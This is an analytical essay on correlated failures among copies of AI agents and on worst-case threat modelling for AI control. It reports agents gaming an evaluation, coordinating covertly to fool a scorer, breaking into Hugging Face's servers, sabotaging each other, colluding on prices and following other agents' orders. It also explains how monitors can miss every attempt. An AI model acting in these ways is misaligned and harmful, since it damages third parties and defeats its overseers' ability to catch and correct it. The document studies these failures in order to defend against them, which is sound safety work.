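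Mutual prediction can change which action looks best. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who takes the other's choice as fixed does better by defecting. But if a copy of a model believes that another copy will make the same choice as it does with probability r, it expects 3r points from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) from defecting, so cooperating looks better whenever r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but a model could act on it anyway.

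The method for disabling the check might also spread between agents. One agent works it out and mentions it in a shared file, and the others read the file and use it too. Finally, the agents might have a joint plan that gives them different roles, often assigned by a coordinating agent.

### Telling them apart

| Way of acting alike | What the records should show | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
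| Common response | Agents start when they meet the obstacle, even if they have received no messages | Removing the obstacle |
| Mutual prediction | Agents behave differently if they believe the others are absent or run another model | Making the other agents hard to predict |
| Spread by messages | Agents start after reading about the idea | Cutting the channel |
| Joint plan | Agents do different things that are useful only in combination | Removing the coordinators, or keeping the necessary permissions apart |

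The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a company gives many agents the same obstacle and cuts off a random half of them from all messages. If 30% of the isolated agents disabled the check and 90% of the connected ones did, messages would account for 60 percentage points. Without the isolated group, the company could not tell how much of the 90% was due to the messages and how much to the obstacle.

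The four can also combine. A common response may lead many agents to look for help, a message may then give them all the same idea, and a few may start assigning jobs. All of this happened at OpenAI, though there was no clear case of mutual prediction.

### What happened in July

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, and OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days.

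Starting July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing, although it sometimes lets them delegate work. The ExploitGym agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared an internal service for installing software, and some of them discovered they could leave messages there.

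About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board between July 8 and July 13. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness, so they looked for ways to fool it. Many hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. On July 11 one agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers, and hundreds of others joined in. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on July 13.

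OpenAI had not set up the scorer that the agents were worried about, or any other check of their records, so they could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks. They got the false belief from the research paper on ExploitGym, and newcomers then read it on the board as established fact. About 700 agents attacked a company largely because of this shared mistake, which went uncorrected even with 1,200 agents on the board.

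### The cause that the agents shared

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken through the specified weakness. They included these targets unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is usable. An agent with an impossible task tends to try everything else, and the agents that found the shared service while looking for a way to cheat usually had such tasks.

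OpenAI had accidentally run something close to an experiment on whether a common cause was enough. Agents had already been leaving one another messages on the same service in June. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh version of the service, which erased all the messages.

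New agents started running on the evening of July 7. By the next afternoon, some were leaving messages again. About five hours later, another agent created what became the main board, apparently unaware that a board already existed.

Messages on the old board cannot explain why the agents set up new ones, so the habit must have come from something else they had in common, possibly the impossible tasks or the weights. The weights are a candidate because OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May, and training may have rewarded the ones that did. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the tasks and the weights each contributed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

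The agents' mailboxes show how an idea that agents reach separately can then spread by copying. On July 9 one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, and Wijk and colleagues believe it did so independently. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. Within minutes another agent had inspected it and copied the setup, which it described in its reasoning as a new convention.

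Agents could also understand messages that seem far too cryptic on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Shared weights may therefore make messages more effective and some of them unnecessary.

The agents were poor judges of why they were acting alike. When others began posting on the main board, the agent that had started it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, although it had inspired them to post. An investigator who relied on that agent's reasoning would have mistaken behavior that spread from one agent to others for a response that each agent arrived at independently.

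### How the attack spread

In the early hours of July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Once an agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation quickly rose to over 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. That is at least about 480 agents, so most of the roughly 220 others must have arrived more recently.

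Such a sharp jump after one announcement is strong evidence that messages between agents contributed to it. If the agents had only been responding similarly to the same situation, hundreds of them would have had to find the same way in within hours of each other. However, the agents already had the goal of fooling the scorer, and the announcement mostly told them where they might learn how.

Their stated reasons support this. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons:

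| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely. The labels are also based on what the agents wrote, and an agent that joined because everyone else had could still have written about the scorer. One agent gave both explanations: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

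The board's growth looks more like people finding a notice in a public place than like the simple contagion model, where each affected copy influences a few others. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. After six hours only 76 had, and the larger increases came when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. The number of agents the board reached depended mainly on how many came looking, so a company could not have estimated the danger from how many others each agent contacted.

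### Agents that gave orders

About ten hours after the main board appeared, a new agent told the founder that it had the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research. Anthropic had argued in April that its own model was unlikely to manage this kind of handover unnoticed. At OpenAI, the plan continued after the agent that began it was no longer involved, although nobody was watching closely.

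The successor became the board's most prominent coordinator. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with it. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work into "lanes" with different jobs. This division is the best evidence of a joint plan, because many of the jobs made sense only as part of a larger effort.

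The agents also developed rules for holding, vetoing and taking over work. In one case, an agent took over from an unresponsive agent only after announcing a countdown and waiting for objections. In another, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. This coordination was less orderly than the agents' vocabulary suggests, because they sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored an instruction to wait.

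Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Coordinators recruited agents that were low on budget to try experiments that could end their runs, and pressured those that hesitated. One agent with a very large budget left wrote that its prospects were probably already near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they were giving up less than it seems. Even so, an agent concerned only with its own score would have had no reason to help.

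Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had trained its models to take orders from other agents. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI believes training models to work under an orchestrating agent played an important part. If so, all the copies were equally ready to follow one another's instructions because they had the same weights. Such a flaw might have no effect in a copy working alone but become dangerous as soon as another copy starts assigning it tasks.

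Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the analysis had rated as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity then fell sharply. The fall is weak evidence of how much the attack depended on the coordinators, because many of their followers stopped too and the attack had found little that was useful for fooling the scorer.

### Who reached the board, and who refused

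The figure of over 90% does not measure the chance that an OpenAI agent would join an attack if someone suggested it. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most about 6% of the agents that OpenAI launched used the board, and at most 3.5% joined the attack. Those percentages don't measure that chance either, because most of the other agents probably never saw the invitation.

The agents that did see it were mostly those already looking for a way to cheat. They may have joined so readily because something about those copies, or their situation, would have led them to cheat anyway. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board, so their data contain no comparison group. Nobody knows how an agent with a solvable task would have responded to the same messages.

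A few of the agents on the board held back. One recognised that uploading harmful files to Hugging Face was malicious and decided not to take part. Another gained the ability to delete or restart the company's machines and chose not to use it, but continued with the rest of the attack. A third asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. One of the agents most responsible for the attack vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent complied.

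In these cases, agents with the same weights and the same board did not always act the same way. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. That result should worry a company that hopes one honest copy will report the others.

The agents did not all run the same model either, so joining the attack did not require identical weights. About 95% of the attackers ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for contact with the board. Sol agents may therefore have joined less readily, or fewer of them may have been running on July 11.

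The investigation had several limits. OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the formal scope began on June 26. The researchers could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

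Sol, a model involved in the attack, did much of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it suggested that a malicious change to Hugging Face's code might be less concerning because the agent had approval from the board. They found no sign that Sol had lied, but could not rule it out. The totals for messages and agents are probably sound, but the accounts of the agents' motives deserve less confidence.

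### Separate runs that were not separate

In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a smaller incident in its own testing. Its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation of hacking ability. According to the technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity took place between July 25 and 28, and the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm.

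The agents made 122 runs at two challenges. They took unsanctioned action in ten of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. If those actions had been spread randomly across the runs, they would have affected about 18 runs. Their concentration in ten suggests that when something in a run led an agent to misbehave, the agent tended to misbehave again.

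AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards to measure what they could do. Out-Law notes that AISI had not explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing online. It also reports that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. This is less plausible for AISI, because it is a government body and doesn't sell models.

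Anderson reports that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. This makes it harder to calculate a failure rate from such tests. An evaluator would normally treat 122 attempts as 122 independent observations, but there are fewer if one run leaves something behind that changes the next. Resetting the agent between runs is not enough to make the runs independent if agents can leave things on the internet.

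### Copies that fixed prices

In controlled experiments, researchers can decide whether to let copies communicate. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where each sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they coordinated through messages, starting to collude almost immediately and explicitly agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

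The second result has at least two explanations. Each agent may have copied the prices it saw, which would be a common response. Or each may have kept its price high because it expected the others to match any cut, which would be mutual prediction. Telling the agents that a round is the last could distinguish the two. An agent that only copies prices would carry on as before, while one that had been deterred by the threat of retaliation would now have a reason to cut its price. Anthropic does not report such a test.

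Closing the message channel did not end the collusion, because the public list gave the agents enough information to continue. A company that blocks messages between its coding agents may have the same problem if the agents can all see the shared code.

But copies do not always act in their common interest. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Copies that expected each other to make matching choices, and acted on that expectation, should have cooperated. In this game, at least, the agents made the same choice but did not use their similarity to make a better one.

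### Copies that fought each other

Copies can follow one hidden plan only if they have the same goal. Anthropic tested what happens when copies are given conflicting instructions. In each episode, three copies of one model had four hours to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. At the start, none of them had information about the others.

Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Copies of the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

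Copies of a model can have different aims even though they share weights. Each copy took its aim from its own instructions and pursued it against otherwise identical copies. An analyst should not infer that agents share a plan just because they all run the same model.

Yet the copies were highly correlated. They misread the situation in the same way and escalated in the same way, even while working against each other. A company that gave its agents opposing goals so that they would keep each other in check could end up with all of them attacking its systems at once.

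The truces are not entirely reassuring either. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest between their programming languages and let the winner keep the program. The copy working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour it. The losers then gave up the task their user had assigned. Many copies asked a human to step in at other times, but in these episodes they settled the matter among themselves.

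### How far misalignment can spread

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that these incidents should change how developers think about context-dependent misalignment, which they usually treat as the milder danger. He argues that something in the context can reach many copies at once and cause a large group of them to suddenly become misaligned, even though no copy has a lasting hidden goal.

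He describes two routes. A misaligned idea may pass from agent to agent, or many agents may encounter the same feature of a shared environment, such as a passage in a company's code or on a popular website. The code library that misleads all 1,000 coding agents is an example of the second route, so cutting off messages between the agents would not help.

If Anderson is right, evidence that a model has no coherent goals across contexts cannot by itself support a safety case, because neither route requires such goals. He accepts that copies secretly working together towards one goal would be more dangerous. He considers Anthropic's August assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates how far correlated failures could reach. He recommends that monitors always run a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

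There is still little experimental evidence on how misaligned ideas spread between agents. Anderson cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), which found that the risks are currently easy to mitigate. He suggests that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread, since researchers have to guess which ideas would spread. This is a fair point, but people could use it to dismiss almost any reassuring result. He also cites Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on spread through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter or monitor because the messages need not contain anything suspicious.

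Other work Anderson cites suggests that judging agents one at a time can miss what a group does. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model acting alone. Makins and colleagues showed that monitoring each agent's record separately fails when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

Anderson also expects groups of misbehaving agents to develop more ambitious goals over time, partly because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help. He admits that the evidence from July is mixed. The agents did look for each other after getting stuck, as he would predict, but despite all their effort, they remained focused on passing a test.

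The July incident is limited evidence about spread, largely because there was no comparison group. Anderson himself says that the strength of the spread is unclear, because agents that were already cheating may have used the messages to justify what they were inclined to do. The jump from 20% to over 90% shows that messages can direct such agents to a new target within hours, but not that messages can turn a well-behaved agent into a dangerous one. That second possibility is more worrying for a company whose agents mostly have ordinary tasks.

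The conditions of the test also make it hard to generalise. OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring for these evaluations and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not assess this, but they think the safeguards against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Detection would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, though, and the evaluation continued after OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert in June.

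## Arguments for and against assuming the worst case

After hundreds of agents attacked a company in July 2026 over a scorer that did not exist, it is tempting to assume the worst of every model from now on. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Nobody knows what aims a frontier model has, or what its copies would do together.
2. A defence that holds against a stronger adversary also holds against a weaker one.
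3. Underestimating the adversary could be catastrophic.

If all three are true, a company with 1,000 coding agents should prepare for copies that follow one hidden plan, and those preparations will also protect against every milder danger.

### What follows from not knowing

Uncertainty about a model's aims is a reason to consider several possibilities, not just the worst. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for pessimism that people often confuse. One is that something is searching for a way to beat you. If ten people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap they miss, however rare such traps are. Another is that most possible outcomes are bad, so even a random choice would probably turn out badly.

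Assuming the worst case can make more sense for running a model than for training it. The training procedure isn't trying to harm anyone, so if it could produce a few dangerous models among many safe ones, the risk depends on how common the dangerous ones are. But a dangerous model, once it exists, may look for a way past its overseers, and closing nine routes out of ten then achieves little if the model can find the tenth.

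How much progress a result represents therefore depends on which cases remain. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a tenfold improvement if the remaining cases are a random sample of the original ones. But if the method mainly removed the scheming that was easiest to see, the remaining cases could still cause most of the damage.

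*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that highly capable systems seek out edge cases, which effectively makes every deployment a worst case. But this argument applies to systems that already pursue objectives at odds with human values. The company doesn't know whether a particular model does so, and it can't tell from the model's ability alone.

### When a stronger adversary covers a weaker one

The second premise is a claim about containment. Let S be the set of everything the stronger adversary might do and W the same for the weaker one. Let L(D, a) be the harm if the company uses defence D and the adversary takes action a. If every action in W is also in S, then

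max L(D, a) over W ≤ max L(D, a) over S.

If a company limits the harm from every action a strong adversary could take, it also limits the harm from any weaker adversary whose possible actions are all among them. This is why a design that survives Byzantine faults also survives crashes. The argument fails if the weaker adversary can do something the stronger one can't, or if the company has left out any of the stronger adversary's possible actions, including those a sensible adversary would never choose.

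A defence based on deterrence covers only the sensible actions. Suppose the company catches 10% of sabotage attempts and has told its agents that it will retrain the model after the first one. A planner that gains G from success and loses C from getting caught will hold back if

0.1 × C > 0.9 × G,

which means that C has to be more than nine times G. A planner with a long-term aim might hold back every time. A confused copy that takes the live system for a simulation has no reason to, so it goes ahead as often as before. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of such confusion on a given day, the company still gets an average of one dangerous change a day. Its defence stops the more capable adversary and does nothing about the weaker one.

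Anthropic says Mythos 5's actions when it uploaded a malicious package were consistent with knowing that it was on the real internet, so the upload is not a clear case of such confusion.

Game theorists have studied a related problem in security games, where a defender commits to a plan and an attacker observes it before picking a target. The standard analysis assumes a flawless attacker who always picks the target with the highest payoff. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, simulated computer networks with decoys and compared plans made for a flawless attacker with plans made for a fallible one. Their fallible attacker picks target j with a probability proportional to

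exp(λ × Uⱼ),

where Uⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff from that target. When λ is zero the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker approaches flawlessness.

The plan for a fallible attacker did better than the plan for a flawless one in all 144 combinations of network, assumed λ and true λ, though in one network of 16 machines the gain was at most 0.49 points on results of about −77. With an older scoring of the same vulnerabilities, the plan for a flawless attacker was predicted to score −63 but scored about −80. The shortfall arose because the standard analysis assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between several targets picks the one best for the defender, which is not the worst case.

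A defender who knew exactly how confused the attacker was still did worst against a moderately confused one. On a network of eight machines, the defender's best result was −51.2 against that attacker and −48.9 against a flawless one. This is possible because the two sides value the machines differently, so the choice that is best for the attacker isn't always the worst for the defender. If the attacker's gain always equalled the defender's loss, confusion could never make an attacker more damaging.

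These results come from simulated attackers and don't show that planning for an attacker's mistakes is always better. Rahman and colleagues also tested one fixed plan, designed for a fallible attacker, against 18 kinds of attacker. It lost narrowly to four, all of which put much of their effort into the single best target.

Containment can also fail because too many agents go wrong at once. Even without a skilled adversary, a misleading passage in a code library can lead all 1,000 agents to make the same mistake. A company that has prepared for a brilliant adversary controlling 100 of those agents may be unable to contain an error that affects all of them.

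### How much the size of the harm settles

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research has to put limits on the worst outcomes, because some harms are irreversible and rare events may cause most of the total loss. A 99.9% success rate is excellent on an ordinary benchmark, but the other 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Navaie asks for stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure could be. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie does not propose such a figure for AI, which has no comparable failure records.

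Feakins and colleagues draw on the same industries but start from the individual hazards. Engineers identify each hazard, combine its probability with its severity, reduce the risk and document what remains. Feakins and colleagues point out that if deploying a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, and engineers could no longer use the analysis to tell a careful design from a careless one.

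British safety regulation offers a solution by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

If the possible loss is finite, the value of preventing it depends on its probability. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and a hidden plan has a one in 10,000 chance of causing it in a given year. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a measure that halves the chance is worth at least $5 million a year. If the chance is one in a million, the same measure is worth $50,000. Nobody can currently say which of these invented probabilities is closer to the truth, so a company cannot work out how much to spend from the size of the possible loss alone.

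Navaie's approach is more convincing for irreversible harms, because a company cannot wait for a few to happen to learn how often they occur. Estimating the likely hazards works better for dangerous code changes that the company can count and reverse.

### Designing for a case nobody expects

Some researchers assume the worst case without thinking it likely. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that keeps messages private under that assumption also keeps them private when nobody is listening. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* says that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one.

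A few alignment researchers treat training methods the same way. They propose a method, look for any plausible story in which it produces a model that deliberately deceives its developers, and reject the method if they find one. This can be quicker than measuring how real models behave, and the result doesn't depend on what future models turn out to be like. These researchers try to rule out only failures in which a model uses its intelligence against the people overseeing it, not every mistake.

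A slightly milder version of the worst-case assumption is that if several models fit the training equally well, training will produce the most dangerous one. Researchers can then ignore the uncertain question of which models training tends to favour, but they can still make safety part of the training objective, for example by requiring a system to shut down within a fixed time.

The hard part is showing that a method meets such a standard. Suppose that finding the Nth way a model can fail takes one tester 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th takes about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years, so the tester would not reach the 30th in practice. But if 1,000 copies in use each come across failures at the same rate as the tester, together they will reach the 30th in about 12 days.

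Arguments for assuming the worst case do not make a hidden plan more likely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to expect things to go badly from when to work on the cases where they do. A company may have good reason to fund research on hidden plans without evidence that its own agents have one.

### The cost of assuming too much or too little

If the company assumes that any two agents may be conspiring, it might have a person check every change. At 30 minutes each, checking 1,000 changes a day would take 500 hours, or the work of about 63 people on eight-hour days. Under that much pressure, the reviewers would probably start to skim.

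Preparing for a conspiracy can make ordinary mistakes worse. Banning messages between agents makes plotting harder, but it also stops an agent that has spotted a misleading passage from warning the others. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces such tensions to the difference between threat models in which AI is dangerously competent and those in which it is dangerously incompetent. Also, an analysis that assumes an adversary strong enough to defeat every design can't help developers choose between designs.

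A company that underestimates the threat may see no sign of its mistake for a long time. If it expects copies of a model to make only independent mistakes, it will have one copy review another's work and hire only enough staff to handle a few failures a day. Testing the agents one at a time will seem to confirm that this is enough. Companies are continually tempted to underestimate the threat because they pay for excessive caution every month but may see the harm from too little caution only once.

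### Whether repeated attempts get noticed

Developers argue, more optimistically, that a model that keeps misbehaving will eventually get caught. Anthropic (2025) claimed strong reassurance against routes to harm that require a model to act reliably for a long time without detection, and less reassurance against others. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

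If a monitor catches each attempt with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that it catches at least one of 50 is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

Independence does nearly all the work here. Suppose that with probability b the monitor is blind to this kind of attempt and misses all of them, and that otherwise it catches each one with a probability of 0.1/(1 − b). The chance of catching any single attempt is still 10%, but the chance of catching at least one of 50 becomes

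(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − 0.1/(1 − b))⁵⁰].

| Chance that the monitor is blind to this kind of attempt | Chance of catching at least one of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the monitor either catches every attempt or misses every one. The chance of detection would therefore stay at 1 − b, or 10%, even with a million attempts.

A real safeguard has failed in an all-or-nothing way. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. The filters could not have caught anything in any of them, so the number of exchanges gave no protection.

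Blind spots also make a clean record weaker evidence that a model is behaving well. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is misbehaving, and that a misbehaving model would have made 50 attempts by now. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, a clean record should lower the company's estimate to about 0.1%. If the monitor instead has a 10% chance of catching all 50 attempts and otherwise catches none, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. The evidence is weaker still if the model acts only when it expects to escape notice, because the 10% figure probably comes from tests with less selective behaviour.

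The timing of the attempts also matters. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of getting caught in time, a 1% chance of causing irreversible damage and an 89% chance of doing nothing. If the agents make the 50 attempts one after another and the company stops everything at the first alert, the chance of damage is about 9%. If 50 copies each make one attempt in the same minute, the chance is about 39%, because no alert comes early enough to stop the others.

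### One deployment under three threat models

The company can check each safety claim about its 1,000 agents against three threats: independent mistakes, with a 0.1% chance per agent per day; the misleading passage that reaches every agent on one day in 1,000; and one hidden plan.

| Safety claim | Independent mistakes | Shared flaw | One hidden plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write an average of one dangerous change a day | Holds | Holds, but only over several years | No basis |
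| There are fewer than ten dangerous changes on any day | Fails about one day in nine million | Fails one day in 1,000, with 1,000 changes | No basis |
| A second copy catches nine dangerous changes in ten | Holds if tests support it | Fails if the second copy reads the same passage | Fails |
| The company notices trouble before serious harm | Holds for harms that build up slowly | Depends on a monitor without the flaw and a quick way to stop | No basis |
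| No change to customer records goes live without a person's approval | Holds | Holds | Holds as long as the access controls do |

The shared flaw is fairly easy to guard against. Suppose the reviewers run a different model that catches 90% of the dangerous changes. On the bad day, 100 of the 1,000 changes would still get through. If the company releases changes one at a time and halts all releases after rejecting ten dangerous ones, only about one gets through before the halt. Independent mistakes would almost never trigger the halt, leaving aside false alarms.

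But this calculation also assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. The 1,000 changes might be so alike that the reviewers catch either all of them or none. In that case, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 go live and the rule never applies. The company could test for this by planting several versions of the same flaw and counting how many the reviewers catch.

The halting rule does almost nothing against a hidden plan, because such a plan may need only one change and one dishonest approval. A company that considered only the worst case might therefore dismiss the rule, even though it could prevent most of the harm from a shared flaw.

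The claim about customer records is the only one in the table that still holds if the agents have a hidden plan. If 20 of the day's 1,000 changes affect those records, spending half an hour checking each one takes ten hours, which two people can manage. But the claim doesn't cover the rest of the product, and approval keeps the records safe only if the person approving a dangerous change recognises it as dangerous. The agents might also find a gap in the access controls, as OpenAI's agents did in an environment that was supposed to isolate them.

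An argument that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe would also hold under all three threat models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists total inability as one of four kinds of argument for safety. Depending on what the product does, the company might be able to argue this about its agents, but it could hardly argue that agents it uses to write production code are unable to write a dangerous change.

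The company can assume different adversaries for different parts of its system. It can assume something close to the worst case for the customer records, where a leak is irreversible, and plan for independent mistakes and shared flaws elsewhere.

### What to state about dependence

A sound safety case can still mislead readers about what it covers. The main claim of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming was that a model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the supporting argument covered only harm through scheming. A reader could easily have thought the claim also covered harm from a thousand copies making the same disastrous mistake.

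The same review found no worked examples or empirical evidence for the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Even if the premise is true of people, it may not be true of copies of one model, because 1,000 employees don't normally share one hidden flaw, as 1,000 copies could.

For a deployment like the 1,000 agents, an analysis should state:

- which threat model each safety claim depends on
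- what the writers, reviewers and monitors have in common, including weights, instructions, files and updates
- how often a writer and its reviewer fail together, and on which tasks the company measured this
- how many copies a single cause could affect at once, and how much harm would follow
- what could make the monitors miss every attempt
- whether copies can combine their permissions
- how long it takes to stop all the copies after an alert
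- which changes to the models or the deployment would make the analysis out of date

Someone outside the company should check these statements, but such checks are not yet normal in the field. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its central claim.

The company will not have measured all of this. Where it has not measured dependence, it should report the results under both full dependence and independence. For the 50 attempts, these are 10% and 99.5%.
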